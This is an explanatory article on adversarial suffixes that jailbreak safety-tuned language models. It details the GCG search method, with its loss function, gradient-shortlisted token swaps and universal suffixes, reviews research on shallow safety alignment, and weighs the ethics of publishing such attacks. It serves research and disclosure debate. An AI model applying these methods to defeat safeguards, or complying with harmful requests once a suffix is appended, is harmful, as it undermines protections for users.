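# Adversarial suffixes found on open-weight language models, and the ethics of publishing how to find them

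## Tokens, safety tuning and adversarial suffixes

An adversarial suffix is a string of text, found by automated search, that a user adds to the end of a request to get a language model to answer when it would normally refuse. Many of these strings look like gibberish. Researchers compute them on open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, and some of the strings then also work on commercial chatbots whose inner workings the attacker can't inspect. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) described a method that reliably found such strings, and they released the code. People still disagree about whether they should have published that much.

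### Tokens and refusals

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Cat" is usually one token, while a rare word may take three or four. Every model has a fixed vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of tokens or more. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, written p(next token | tokens so far). After "The capital of France is", "Paris" gets almost all of the probability. The program running the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process, building the answer one token at a time.

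After its main training, a language model continues text in the style of the internet pages it learned from. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) write in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that developers don't release a model in this state because it follows instructions poorly and reproduces the bias and abuse in its training data. Developers therefore train it further. In instruction tuning, they train it on tasks phrased as instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people say which answers they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and developers train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Safety tuning is the part of this later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

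A harmless example shows what refusal amounts to in terms of probabilities. Imagine a developer who has tuned a chatbot to refuse poems about cats. When a user requests one, the model might give "Sorry" a probability of 0.98 as the first token of the reply and "Here" only 0.01. The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so with invented but plausible numbers:

p("Here is a") = 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.007

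Nearly all of the resistance comes from the low probability of the first token. If something in the input raised the probability of "Here" from 0.01 to 0.7, the same product would be about 0.5, and a poem would probably follow. Real models behave somewhat like this. Carlini and colleagues found that once a model begins its reply with harmful text, it continues without any further push. Safety tuning makes the poem unlikely but doesn't remove the model's ability to write one.

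Chat software places the user's message after the developer's standing instructions and any earlier conversation, then adds a marker that opens the model's turn. An attacker writing as the user controls only the user's messages.

### Downloaded models and models behind an interface

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the model has learned. A 2026 CBS News explainer, *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, names Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as a current open-weight model and Anthropic's Claude as a closed one.

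Someone who uses Claude can only send text and get text back, which researchers call black-box access. The company runs the model on its own computers, so it can filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 has white-box access, which means they can read every parameter and compute gradients. A gradient here is a list of numbers that estimates how much a chosen output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. An attacker can use it as a rough guide to which tokens are worth trying.

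A person who holds a model's weights doesn't need a suffix to get past its refusals, because they can edit or train the refusals away. CBS News reported that Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, listed more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", slang for having had refusals removed this way. The two main reasons left to compute a suffix on a downloaded model are to measure how well its safety tuning holds up against a determined search and to find a string that may also work on a model that outsiders can't edit.

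### What the terms mean

A *jailbreak* is any input that makes a safety-tuned model comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a user might get the cat-averse chatbot to recite a cat poem by telling it to play a Victorian novelist with nine cats. Early jailbreaks of ChatGPT were handwritten prompts like this one. They took ingenuity to write, and Zou and colleagues call them brittle in practice.

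An *adversarial suffix* serves the same purpose without a story. The user types "Write a poem about a cat" and pastes a computed string of words, word fragments and punctuation after it. The string doesn't have to make sense to a reader.

A jailbreak is *universal* if the same string works for many different requests. Universality is a matter of degree. In one experiment, Zou and colleagues computed a single suffix using 25 harmful requests to Llama-2, an open-weight chat model from Meta, and then tried it on 100 requests that were not used in the search. It worked on 84.

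An input *transfers* when it works on a model other than the one it was found on. For example, the cat string transfers if a student computes it on a downloaded model and it also works on a different company's chatbot.

The *attack success rate* is the share of test requests for which the attack gets a complying answer. If 60 out of 100 cat requests produce a poem, the rate is 60%. The figure depends on the rule for what counts as a poem. Carlini and colleagues counted a success whenever a chosen rude word appeared anywhere in the output, so they had to count a reply in which the model swore at the user, said it was only kidding and offered to help. Zou and colleagues used two rules in the same paper. For some tests the model had to produce an exact string, and for others it had to make a reasonable attempt at the task, which a human may have to judge. Percentages from different papers therefore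 often can't be compared.

### Computing an input from an output

People normally give a language model an input and see what it outputs. In these attacks, the attacker first chooses an output, such as a reply that begins "Here is a poem about a cat", and then computes an input that makes the model produce it. The attacks "reverse-engineer" an input in this sense, but they don't recover a prompt that somebody once wrote, and the computed input may be a string that nobody has ever typed.

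No formula turns an output back into an input, so the attacker has to search. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 different strings of ten tokens, far too many to try them all. Most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 came from better ways of using gradients to choose the tiny fraction to try.

### Automated attacks on text before July 2023

The basic trick comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), a paper about misspellings. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier that sorted news stories into four topics. They used the gradient to estimate, in a single pass, which change of letter would mislead the classifier most, whereas a black-box attacker would have had to try the changes one by one. In a story about the hundredth birthday of Soweto, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P changed the classifier's label from world news, with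 57% confidence, to science and technology, with 95%. A version that swapped whole words was much less effective. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only replacements that were likely to keep the meaning, and with that restriction they could fool a film-review classifier on just 2% of the reviews it had got right. The restriction makes sense for a classifier, since a review whose meaning has changed may deserve a different label.

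This kind of attack has to start over for every input. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for strings that would work on any input by choosing tokens that lowered the loss (a number measuring how far the model is from the attacker's target) averaged over batches of examples. Putting the words "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive film reviews cut one classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Some triggers also transferred to models that were not used in the search. In a task where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, a search using two models found the single word "nobody", which cut a third model's accuracy on one class of examples from about 91% to 0.5%.

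Wallace and colleagues recognized that universal triggers posed a security risk, because a trigger needs no access to the target model at the moment of use and its finder can pass it to people who couldn't have computed it. They still published their source code, which probably did little harm because the targets were mostly research classifiers and small models.

The search also has uses other than attacks. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used a variant of it to test what a model had learned in training. The method added words chosen by the search and a blank to a film review, then used the word the model predicted for the blank to classify the review as positive or negative. With the handwritten phrase "this movie was" before the blank, a model called RoBERTa classified 85.2% of reviews correctly. Replacing that phrase with "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" raised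 accuracy to 91.4%. A nonsense string can therefore steer a model better than a phrase a person would write, for useful purposes as well as harmful ones.

*Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) presented triggers that look natural to human readers and defended publishing them. It compared their release to hackers publicly exposing software bugs, and said the attacks weren't aimed at real-world systems.

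Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, applied the search to models that write text, using an algorithm called ARCA. For reversal in the plain sense above, they fixed the name of a US senator as the output and searched for a prompt that GPT-2 would complete with it. For Ed Markey, the search returned "Russia USPS chairman". Averaged over prompt lengths, ARCA succeeded in 72% of attempts on GPT-2, against 58% for AutoPrompt. In a small test of transfer, they gave 100 prompts that had drawn toxic comments from GPT-2 to the much larger GPT-3, which produced the same first token for half of them and a toxic reply for a fifth. They conceded that adversaries could use the tool against deployed systems, but thought the gain in transparency outweighed the risk.

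None of these models had been through safety tuning. In June 2023 Carlini and colleagues tried the existing attacks on Vicuna, a safety-tuned open-weight chatbot built on Meta's LLaMA. The attacker could insert up to 30 tokens into the user's turn and had to make the model emit a toxic phrase of one to three tokens. The marker that opens the model's turn always followed the attacker's tokens, so the attacker never controlled the text right before the reply. When the attacker's tokens came after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, 61% on a LLaMA chat model without safety tuning, and 8% on Vicuna. A rival method, GBDA, succeeded 1% of the time on Vicuna.

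Carlini and colleagues tested whether attacks on safety-tuned models were failing because the tuning worked or because the attacks were too weak. They built puzzles with a known solution and a harmless target. For instance, a model nearly always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but if "The first name [" comes before "Barack", the likely next token is a closing bracket. They found rare continuations like this by trying huge numbers of contexts on GPT-2, so they knew for certain that a triggering input existed when they set the attacks to find one. ARCA solved 11.1% of the puzzles, and 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens as the known solution needed. An attack that misses most of the solutions known to exist can't show that a safety-tuned model has none. The puzzles ran only on GPT-2, because brute force takes a lot of compute, but GPT-2 was the easier target.

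Carlini and colleagues had a second reason for suspicion. Some models accept images as well as text, and searching over images is far easier because pixels, unlike tokens, can change by tiny amounts. Images found this way made every such model they tested produce toxic output in every trial. They conjectured that a better search over text would do the same to text-only models.

### The July 2023 paper

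The conjecture proved right about a month later, in a paper co-written by two of the people behind it, Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr. Zou and colleagues describe their search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), as a modest extension of AutoPrompt. On Vicuna, GCG forced an exact harmful string in 88 of 100 cases, compared with 25 for AutoPrompt. When the model only had to attempt the harmful task, GCG reached 99% and AutoPrompt 95%. So a good part of the change since June probably came from aiming for an agreeable opening to the reply instead of a particular rude phrase, and only part from the better search. The search mattered more on Llama-2, where a single GCG suffix worked on 84% of requests not used to find it, compared with 35% for AutoPrompt's.

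Zou and colleagues asked in their paper why nobody had done this earlier. They guessed that the field had developed around work on classifiers, where fooling the model with meaningless text proves little. But a chatbot that gives out dangerous instructions has failed even if the request ended in meaningless text.

The researchers also tried suffixes computed on open-weight models against ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Claude, and some worked, though success rates varied widely. Publication was disputed because they had developed the method on models that anyone could download, it affected products that millions of people used, and they released the code. They had shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic beforehand, and they avoided quoting full suffixes in the paper. But blocking the strings they had found does little against someone who can compute new ones, and they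 didn't know whether anybody could fix the underlying weakness. Some people think full publication was right, since defenders need the attack in order to test against it. Others would have given the companies more time and the public less detail, or would have withheld the method altogether. Much of the disagreement depends on facts that people can check: how often such strings work on commercial products, whether published attacks have led to better defences, how much they add to what attackers could already do, and whether a company that gets a private report actually fixes the flaw.

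## How the search for a triggering input works

To search for a suffix, the attacker needs a way to measure whether one string is closer to working than another. Zou and colleagues scored each string by how likely it made the model to begin its reply with a chosen opening, such as "Sure, here is a poem about a cat". The attacker doesn't specify the poem, because the method relies on the model continuing once it has begun to comply.

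### The loss function

Call the whole input x. It contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the suffix and the marker that opens the model's turn. The attacker may change only the suffix. Call the tokens of the chosen opening y1, y2, …, yH, where H is the number of tokens in it. The loss is

L(x) = −log p(y1, …, yH | x)

Here p(y1, …, yH | x) is the probability that the model, given x, writes exactly those tokens in that order, and log is the natural logarithm. That probability is a product with one factor per token, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

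L(x) = −log p(y1 | x) − log p(y2 | x, y1) − … − log p(yH | x, y1, …, yH−1)

Each term in the loss is a penalty for one token. A token with probability 1 adds 0, one with probability 0.5 adds about 0.7, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. The attacker looks for the suffix with the lowest total loss.

The chatbot that refuses cat poems gave the words "Here is a" probabilities of 0.01, 0.9 and 0.8, so the loss for that opening is 4.6 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 4.9, nearly all of it from the first word. In *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024) tracked the loss on individual target tokens during real GCG searches and concluded that the first token was the main difficulty there too.

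Zou and colleagues used a target that agrees to the request and repeats it, which commits the model to the topic as well as to agreeing. If the target were only the first word, "Sure", a suffix meaning "never mind, tell me a joke" would make that word very likely without producing the requested cat poem. They give two reasons for not using a complete answer as the target. A request has many acceptable answers, so the model might rarely give the one the attacker wrote. A complete answer also fits only one request, which makes it unsuitable for finding a universal suffix.

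A short fixed target also saves a lot of computation. The attacker knows the target tokens in advance, so one pass through the model gives the probabilities of all H of them. Carlini and colleagues point out that to score the harmfulness of a real reply, the attacker would have to generate it token by token and then trace the gradient back through each step.

### Why the opening words matter

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety tuning mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. On a set of 330 harmful instructions, the safety-tuned model Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The version of Llama-2 without safety tuning gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers forced its replies to begin "I apologize, but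 I cannot". The untuned model had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so a few opening words made it look nearly as safe as the tuned one.

Qi and colleagues ran the same harmful answers through tuned and untuned versions of a model and compared the next-token probabilities at each position. The two versions differed a lot over the first few tokens and much less after that. So if a tuned model gets past the opening, it predicts the rest of a harmful answer roughly as the untuned model would. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases, up from almost none. Supplying forty tokens raised this only to 57.0%.

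A model tuned this way can still pass any test that starts from an empty reply, and ordinary training does little to correct the weakness. People who write example answers don't start explaining how to do something harmful and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the score depends on replies the model generated itself, and a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces the bad openings that would lower its score.

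The best evidence that shallow tuning helps explain why suffixes work comes from an experiment by Qi and colleagues. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 examples in which the reply starts harmfully and then breaks off into a refusal, mixed with ordinary tasks to keep the model useful. This training reduced the share of harmful replies from 42.1% to 2.8% when the first five tokens of a harmful reply were supplied, and reduced GCG's success rate from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench, Zou and colleagues' benchmark. But GCG still succeeded about one time in five, and an adaptive attack might have done better.

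Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why tuning mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They measured the probability that two untuned Llama models assigned to each successive token of a given reply. For both refusals and harmful answers, this probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then stayed high. Once a refusal has begun, the untuned model already predicts the rest well, so training on the later tokens changes it only slightly. Lyu and colleagues prove this for an idealized model whose probability for each next token approaches 1. The probabilities they measured levelled off around 0.5, which is high for open-ended text but far from 1, and they acknowledge that the measurements support only a weaker version of the assumption.

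*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the same pattern to position. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind early tokens are adjusted in response to many predictions during training, while a late token influences few. If the cause is instead predictability, a surprising token late in a reply should still teach the model a lot. Qi and colleagues' training examples contain such surprises, because a refusal is unexpected in the middle of a list of instructions, and they worked well. That seems to favour predictability, though it doesn't rule out a contribution from position.

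Later work also qualifies the claim that tuning reaches only a few tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed unsafe tokens at each position in a reply. A standard training method produced average suppression of 3.3 on the paper's scale between positions 20 and 100, so it had some effect well past the opening. Training in stages raised that average to 9.0. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined models' internal states partway through harmful answers. When the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn, the state at that marker distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones, and the distinction grew clearer as the answer got longer. The models' internal states apparently still registered the harm while the models continued writing the answer.

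Depth may also be the wrong goal for safety training. Lyu and colleagues found that a model can slide into a harmful answer even after a long stretch of refusal, so they want training to teach recovery at any point in a reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety tuning as shallow, but it presents a model trained to assess the user's intent and commit to a decision before answering. In that model, the effect of training spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. The pattern that Qi and colleagues found therefore depends on how developers train a model, but even in this design an early decision largely determines the rest of the reply.

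### Why text is harder to search than images

Attackers can use ordinary gradient descent on images. They compute which direction of change lowers the loss, shift every pixel slightly in that direction and repeat. A gradient is accurate for small changes, which is why this worked so well for Carlini and colleagues, who started from random noise. Attacking LLaVA, one of the models they tested, required at most about a third as much change to the starting image as attacking the others.

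An attacker has to change a suffix by replacing whole tokens, such as "tea" with "cat", because there is nothing in between. A suffix of 20 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000 can take 32,000^20 forms, or about 10^90.

With a 20-token suffix and a 32,000-token vocabulary, an attacker who changes one token at a time has about 640,000 swaps to consider at each step. Scoring them all exactly means running the model 640,000 times for a single change. At a hundred runs per second, that would take nearly two hours, and a search needs many such changes.

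### Using the gradient to shortlist swaps

GCG avoids this problem with a method that Ebrahimi and colleagues introduced for classifiers. It represents each token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. The entry for the token present is 1 and the others are 0. In a six-token vocabulary of cat, dog, tea, moon, salt and purr, "tea" is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0).

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. It normally does this by looking up a row in a table, and a lookup has no gradient. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) explains that multiplying the token's one-hot vector by the table gives the same row, and that this multiplication has a gradient. The attacker can therefore estimate how the loss would change if the input contained slightly less "tea" and slightly more "cat", even though no real text corresponds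 to that mixture.

The gradient at one position is a list g with one number per token in the vocabulary. For replacing token a with token b, the estimated change in loss is

estimated change = g_b − g_a

where g_a and g_b are the entries for the old token and the new one. One forward pass through the model and one backward pass give g at every position, so the attacker gets estimates for all 640,000 swaps at about the cost of scoring a few strings.

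They are only estimates, because the gradient gives the slope of the loss at the current string, and the formula assumes that this slope stays the same all the way from "tea" to "cat". A large jump can easily break that assumption, so Zou and colleagues used the gradient only to make a shortlist. In each round, GCG keeps the most promising replacements for every position, draws a random sample of swaps from those shortlists, runs the model on each resulting string to get its exact loss, and makes the swap with the lowest loss. It then computes a new gradient for the next round. The loss can occasionally rise, because GCG as published takes the best string in the sample even if the current one was better.

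AutoPrompt follows nearly the same procedure as GCG, except that it chooses one position in advance and tests replacements only there, while GCG compares swaps at all positions. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of exact checks per round and were surprised by how much this small difference in procedure mattered.

### A toy example

In this example, the model's entire vocabulary is the six tokens above. The user's request is "dog", followed by two positions where the attacker can put any of the tokens, and the attacker wants the model to reply "purr". All the numbers are invented.

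The search starts from "dog tea tea". The model gives "purr" a probability of 0.05, so the loss is −log 0.05 = 3.00. With five possible replacements at each of two positions, there are ten single swaps. Suppose the gradient at the first free position, in the order cat, dog, tea, moon, salt, purr, is

g = (−1.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, −1.0, 0.3)

Replacing "tea" with "cat" should then change the loss by −1.9 − 0.2 = −2.1, to 0.90. Replacing it with "salt" should change the loss by −1.0 − 0.2 = −1.2, to 1.80. These are the two best estimates at this position. Suppose that at the second position the two best are "moon" and "cat". The attacker runs the model on the four resulting strings and gets exact values:

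| New string | Estimated loss | Exact probability of "purr" | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog cat tea | 0.90 | 0.08 | 2.53 |
| dog salt tea | 1.80 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| dog tea moon | 2.10 | 0.04 | 3.22 |
| dog tea cat | 2.30 | 0.11 | 2.21 |

The gradient ranked "cat" in the first position highest, and a person would probably have picked it too. It lowers the loss, but by much less than estimated. Putting "moon" in the second position raises the loss. The best of the four swaps is "salt", which raises the probability of "purr" from 0.05 to 0.20 and lowers the loss from 3.00 to 1.61. Finding it took four exact checks instead of ten. The next round starts from "dog salt tea" with a new gradient.

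The toy example also shows how such a search can get stuck. Suppose that "dog moon purr" would give the target a probability of 0.60, but that changing either free token on its own makes the target less likely. A search that keeps only the best single swap would not be guided toward that string. With six tokens, the attacker could try all 36 strings, but they can't try 10^90, so luck plays a part. Cardoso and colleagues used GCG for a harmless purpose, finding text that strongly activates a chosen internal feature of a model, and the starting text strongly affected whether it succeeded. Searches run in parallel often ended with very different losses.

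### From one request to many

A suffix computed for a single request may work only for that request. To get a universal one, Zou and colleagues added up the losses for several requests, each with its own target opening:

total loss = L1 + L2 + … + Lm

Here m is the number of requests, and every term uses the same suffix. Each request produces its own gradient, and their sum gives a shortlist of swaps that look promising overall. The exact check then uses the total loss.

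Suppose two requests each start with a loss of 3.0. One swap cuts the first loss to 1.0 but raises the second to 4.5, for a total of 5.5. Another cuts both to 2.2, for a total of 4.4. The search makes the second swap, even though the first swap works better on the first request. With 25 requests in the sum, the search rarely picks a swap that depends on the wording of just one. Zou and colleagues also summed losses over several models that share a vocabulary, and the suffixes they tried on commercial products came from those searches.

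A suffix computed for a single harmful request can also work on others. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) describes 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma 2, a small open-weight model, each computed for one request. Most showed some universality, which the researchers defined as succeeding on at least 2% of the requests they tried, a low bar. The suffixes varied widely in strength.

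The same experiment suggests that making an agreeable opening more likely is only part of how a suffix works. If that were its only effect, the suffix would be useless once somebody had supplied the opening. But when the researchers supplied it, most of the suffixes still raised the success rate compared with random strings. So the search seems to find strings with effects that its loss function doesn't measure.

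### Other ways of searching

Some methods let each position hold a blend of tokens, adjust the blend smoothly as if it were an image, and convert it to real tokens at the end, which can undo much of the progress. PEZ and GBDA, which Zou and colleagues compared with GCG, are two different attempts at this kind of smooth optimization for text. Other methods can work without the gradient. In a beam search, the attacker keeps a set of promising strings, extends each with tokens that the model considers likely, and keeps the extensions with the lowest loss. Evolutionary methods repeatedly alter a varied set of strings and select among them, and some use the gradient to suggest alterations. Several of these methods also reward readable text, which GCG does not. All of them need a score, and for attacks on refusals that score is often the likelihood that the model's reply opens agreeably.

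### The 2023 results

Zou and colleagues compared GCG with three earlier methods on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. In the exact-string test, the target strings ran from 3 to 44 tokens and averaged 16, and the computed tokens made up the user's entire message. In the held-out test, one universal suffix per model had to work on requests not used to find it. The table gives success rates in percent:

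| Method | Exact string, Vicuna | Exact string, Llama-2 | Held-out requests, Vicuna | Held-out requests, Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88 | 57 | 98 | 84 |
| AutoPrompt | 25 | 3 | 98 | 35 |
| PEZ | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| GBDA | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Forcing a model to produce an exact string is the harder task, and it separates the methods most clearly. On Vicuna's held-out requests, AutoPrompt did as well as GCG, so Vicuna's safety tuning was too weak to show which search was better. On Llama-2, oddly, GCG succeeded only 56% of the time when Zou and colleagues computed a separate suffix for each request, while a single universal suffix succeeded on 84% of held-out requests. One possible reason is that summing the loss over many requests steers the search away from swaps that happen to lower the loss on one request but don't help the search progress.

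The exact-string test requires no judgement, but it measures control over the output more than danger, since the attacker already has the string. The other test counted any reasonable attempt at an answer, even an incorrect one. Zou and colleagues chose this standard because models differ in what they know, and a small model may willingly give instructions that don't work. The 84% figure is therefore a rate of compliance, and is weak evidence of how much useful help a malicious user would have received.

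Many later studies used a cruder rule that counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared that rule with another language model, GPT-4o, which judged whether each reply was actually harmful. For a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the success rate was 93.3% by the phrase rule and 62.6% by GPT-4o. For Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 68.7% and 39.9%. GPT-4o's success rate was therefore lower by roughly a third for the first model, and by more for the second. GPT-4o can make mistakes too, but the phrase rule is clearly too generous because it counts even gibberish as a success.

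The choice of requests also matters. Qi and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat with two sets of harmful requests, and it succeeded on 65.6% of one set and 36.5% of the other. Liu and colleagues report an even bigger drop from the 2023 figure of 84%. A universal GCG suffix for the 7B Llama-2 chat model worked on 19.5% of test requests in HarmBench, a later benchmark with its own trained classifier as judge. The same procedure reached between 69% and 84% on three other open-weight models, so GCG still worked. Both the requests and the judge had changed, so these numbers alone don't show how much each contributed to the drop.

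Tan and colleagues also attacked GPT-OSS-20B, a larger open-weight model from OpenAI, and GCG succeeded on only 4.0% of AdvBench requests and 12.3% of a separate set of coding requests. They suggest that larger models are harder to search, which may be right, but their three models differ in much more than size, including who trained them and how. They also ran a smaller search than usual to save computation, which may account for part of the low success rate.

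## The case for publishing attack methods in full

GCG is a small change to a search method that had been public since 2020. In a short ethics statement, Zou and colleagues justified publishing it by arguing that it was straightforward to implement, that similar techniques had already appeared in the literature, and that any dedicated team wanting harmful text from a language model would have found it. They added that people were already sharing handwritten jailbreaks, so releasing an automated method did little extra harm "for the time being".

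Publication gave little help to either skilled or unskilled attackers. A skilled team could have worked out the method alone, and someone without those skills could already copy a handwritten jailbreak from the internet.

Another argument for publishing is timing. Zou and colleagues expected the risk to grow as people gave models tasks to carry out on their own, and they hoped the paper would make the danger clear. If so, publishing in 2023 risked less harm than publishing later. Matt Fredrikson, a co-author, makes the same point in Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*. He thought toxic text from a chatbot might not do especially severe harm, but he worried about later systems that would operate without human supervision. In a December 2023 talk, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, his co-author Zico Kolter (2023) got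 ChatGPT to explain how to hotwire a car, then said he had no idea whether the instructions were right.

The premise that any dedicated team would have found the attack seems fair for 2023. The failures that Carlini and colleagues reported a month earlier suggest that the answer wasn't obvious to experts, but they had also predicted that a better search would work. Moving from open-weight models to commercial ones took even less effort. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Zifan Wang decided to try the attack on ChatGPT while the team was discussing its results, and to their surprise it worked. However, the two papers shared authors, so this wasn't a case of separate teams finding the same thing.

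The claim about handwritten jailbreaks is weaker. Zou and colleagues wrote on their project page that companies can often patch handwritten jailbreaks easily, whereas their method could produce a virtually unlimited number of attacks. The code therefore gives people a way to make new attacks, which a list of old prompts does not. The added harm was small mostly because a jailbroken chatbot in 2023 couldn't do much.

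### What Zou and colleagues released

Zou and colleagues gave the companies little notice before publishing. Cade Metz (2023) reported in the New York Times on 27 July, the day the paper came out, that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had learned of the methods earlier that week. Kolter later said the team had told the companies "a little bit beforehand".

The team released the paper, the code and the test data. In the paper they quoted only fragments of suffixes and cut detailed dangerous instructions from the sample replies. The project page went further and showed recorded examples of ChatGPT complying after a suffix. The team chose these examples because the requests were vague or indirect enough to do little harm, and they warned that some of "the exact strings included here" would probably stop working. Metz printed one suffix and wrote that the team had revealed some and held back others.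 Discover Magazine's *Adversarial Attack Makes ChatGPT Produce Objectionable Content* reported that the team had published only parts of the prompts, which is true of the paper but not of the project page. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) tried one of the published strings on ChatGPT the day the paper appeared, and it worked.

Withholding adversarial strings while releasing the code that generates them is hard to defend as a consistent policy. Companies can block published strings, but anyone with the code can generate new ones. Someone worried about determined attackers would have withheld the code first.

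The best argument for publishing the code but withholding the finished strings is that anyone can copy and paste a string, while running the code takes suitable hardware and some skill. Withholding the strings keeps casual users from trying them before the companies have blocked them. That reasoning is coherent, but posting even one working string on a public web page undercuts it. The team may have thought a demonstration that outsiders could check was worth the risk.

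A better reason to release the code is that defenders need it more than the strings. An old string mostly tests whether somebody has blocked that string. With the code, a developer can compute new attacks against its latest model and check whether the weakness remains.

### Reactions in July 2023

Some of the coverage overstated the result. Metz wrote that anyone could now get nearly unlimited harmful information from any of the leading chatbots. The Center for AI Safety, where some of the researchers behind the attack worked, called companies' safety controls "almost useless" against it in *AI Safety Newsletter #17*. But Zou and colleagues had got Claude 2 to comply with only about 2% of their test requests, even when they counted a request as a success if any one of several suffixes worked.

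The companies' replies, as Metz reported them, were polite but gave little detail. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company appreciated the disclosure and was consistently working to make its models more robust. Google's spokesman said that Bard already had important guardrails and that the company would continue to improve them. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic said the company was researching ways to stop such attacks and that there was "more work to be done". In these statements, none of the companies objected to publication or promised a fix.

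Somesh Jha, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who also worked at Google, told Metz that the paper was a "game changer" that could force the industry to rethink how it built guardrails. He thought a series of such discoveries could lead to legislation.

By December, Kolter believed the companies had only blocked the exact string printed in the newspaper. He still thought releasing the code had been right. If he was right about the companies, a longer delay might have achieved very little, since a delay gives developers time to fix a flaw and nobody knew how to fix this one. But he was reporting an impression, and in the same talk he described a period when the attacks had stopped working on ChatGPT, so OpenAI had probably done more than block that string.

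### The argument from computer security

People who favour full publication often draw on an older tradition in cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captured a complete description of it. Only the key, which is short and easy to change, should need to be secret. Descriptions leak, and an army that relies on keeping them secret may not notice when its cipher has stopped protecting it.

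Software researchers took this further in the 1990s, when many of them believed that vendors were ignoring private reports of security flaws. They began posting the details on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, a practice known as full disclosure. They argued that criminals may already know about a flaw, in which case secrecy keeps only the users ignorant, while users who know about it can protect themselves, for example by switching off the affected feature. They also argued that vendors would find angry customers harder to ignore than private emails.

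*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) likens the search for jailbreaks to the search for zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that the vendor doesn't yet know about. It also compares safety tuning to the security that engineers added to internet routing after it was already in use.

By Kerckhoffs's standard, safety tuning was never secure if it worked only while nobody knew how to search for suffixes. A company can keep a closed model's weights secret, but the 2023 results showed that attackers can sometimes get around the tuning without them. In *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2023) worried that people would use these results to argue against open models, because inspecting open models reveals weaknesses that attackers can exploit in closed ones. He called this "a terrible argument" because he considered what researchers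 learn from open systems essential to hardening closed ones.

Schneier's own post weakens the analogy, because he didn't think anyone would ever be able to secure language models fully against such attacks. Kerckhoffs was advising designers to build systems that stay secure even when people know how they work. His advice doesn't show that it's harmless to publish a break in an existing system that nobody can repair. An army can replace a broken cipher. In 2023 a chatbot company could block individual strings, add filters or withdraw the product, but none of these resembles an ordinary software patch.

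Part of the argument for full disclosure holds even when there is no patch. A business that knows about the weakness can decide not to let a chatbot read strangers' emails and send money. Kolter argued this in his talk. He used ChatGPT all the time and didn't want people to stop using it, but he wanted them to be "widely aware" of the weakness so that they would deploy models with it in mind.

### Defences that only look strong

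A defence that has faced only weak attacks may look stronger than it is. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recently published defences for image classifiers. They found that seven relied on making gradients useless to an attacker, which stops a standard gradient attack but doesn't remove the inputs that fool the model. They designed attacks for those seven defences and broke six completely and one partly.

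Something similar soon happened with language models. Anyone who concluded from the failed attacks of June 2023 that Vicuna was safe was badly wrong, as GCG showed a month later. Without a published attack, they might have gone on believing it.

*Claudini* (2026) concludes from this history that anyone proposing a defence should at least test it against attacks that AI agents have tailored to it. The paper describes how AI agents devised new attacks on open-weight models, and it was released with the code and every attack method the agents found.

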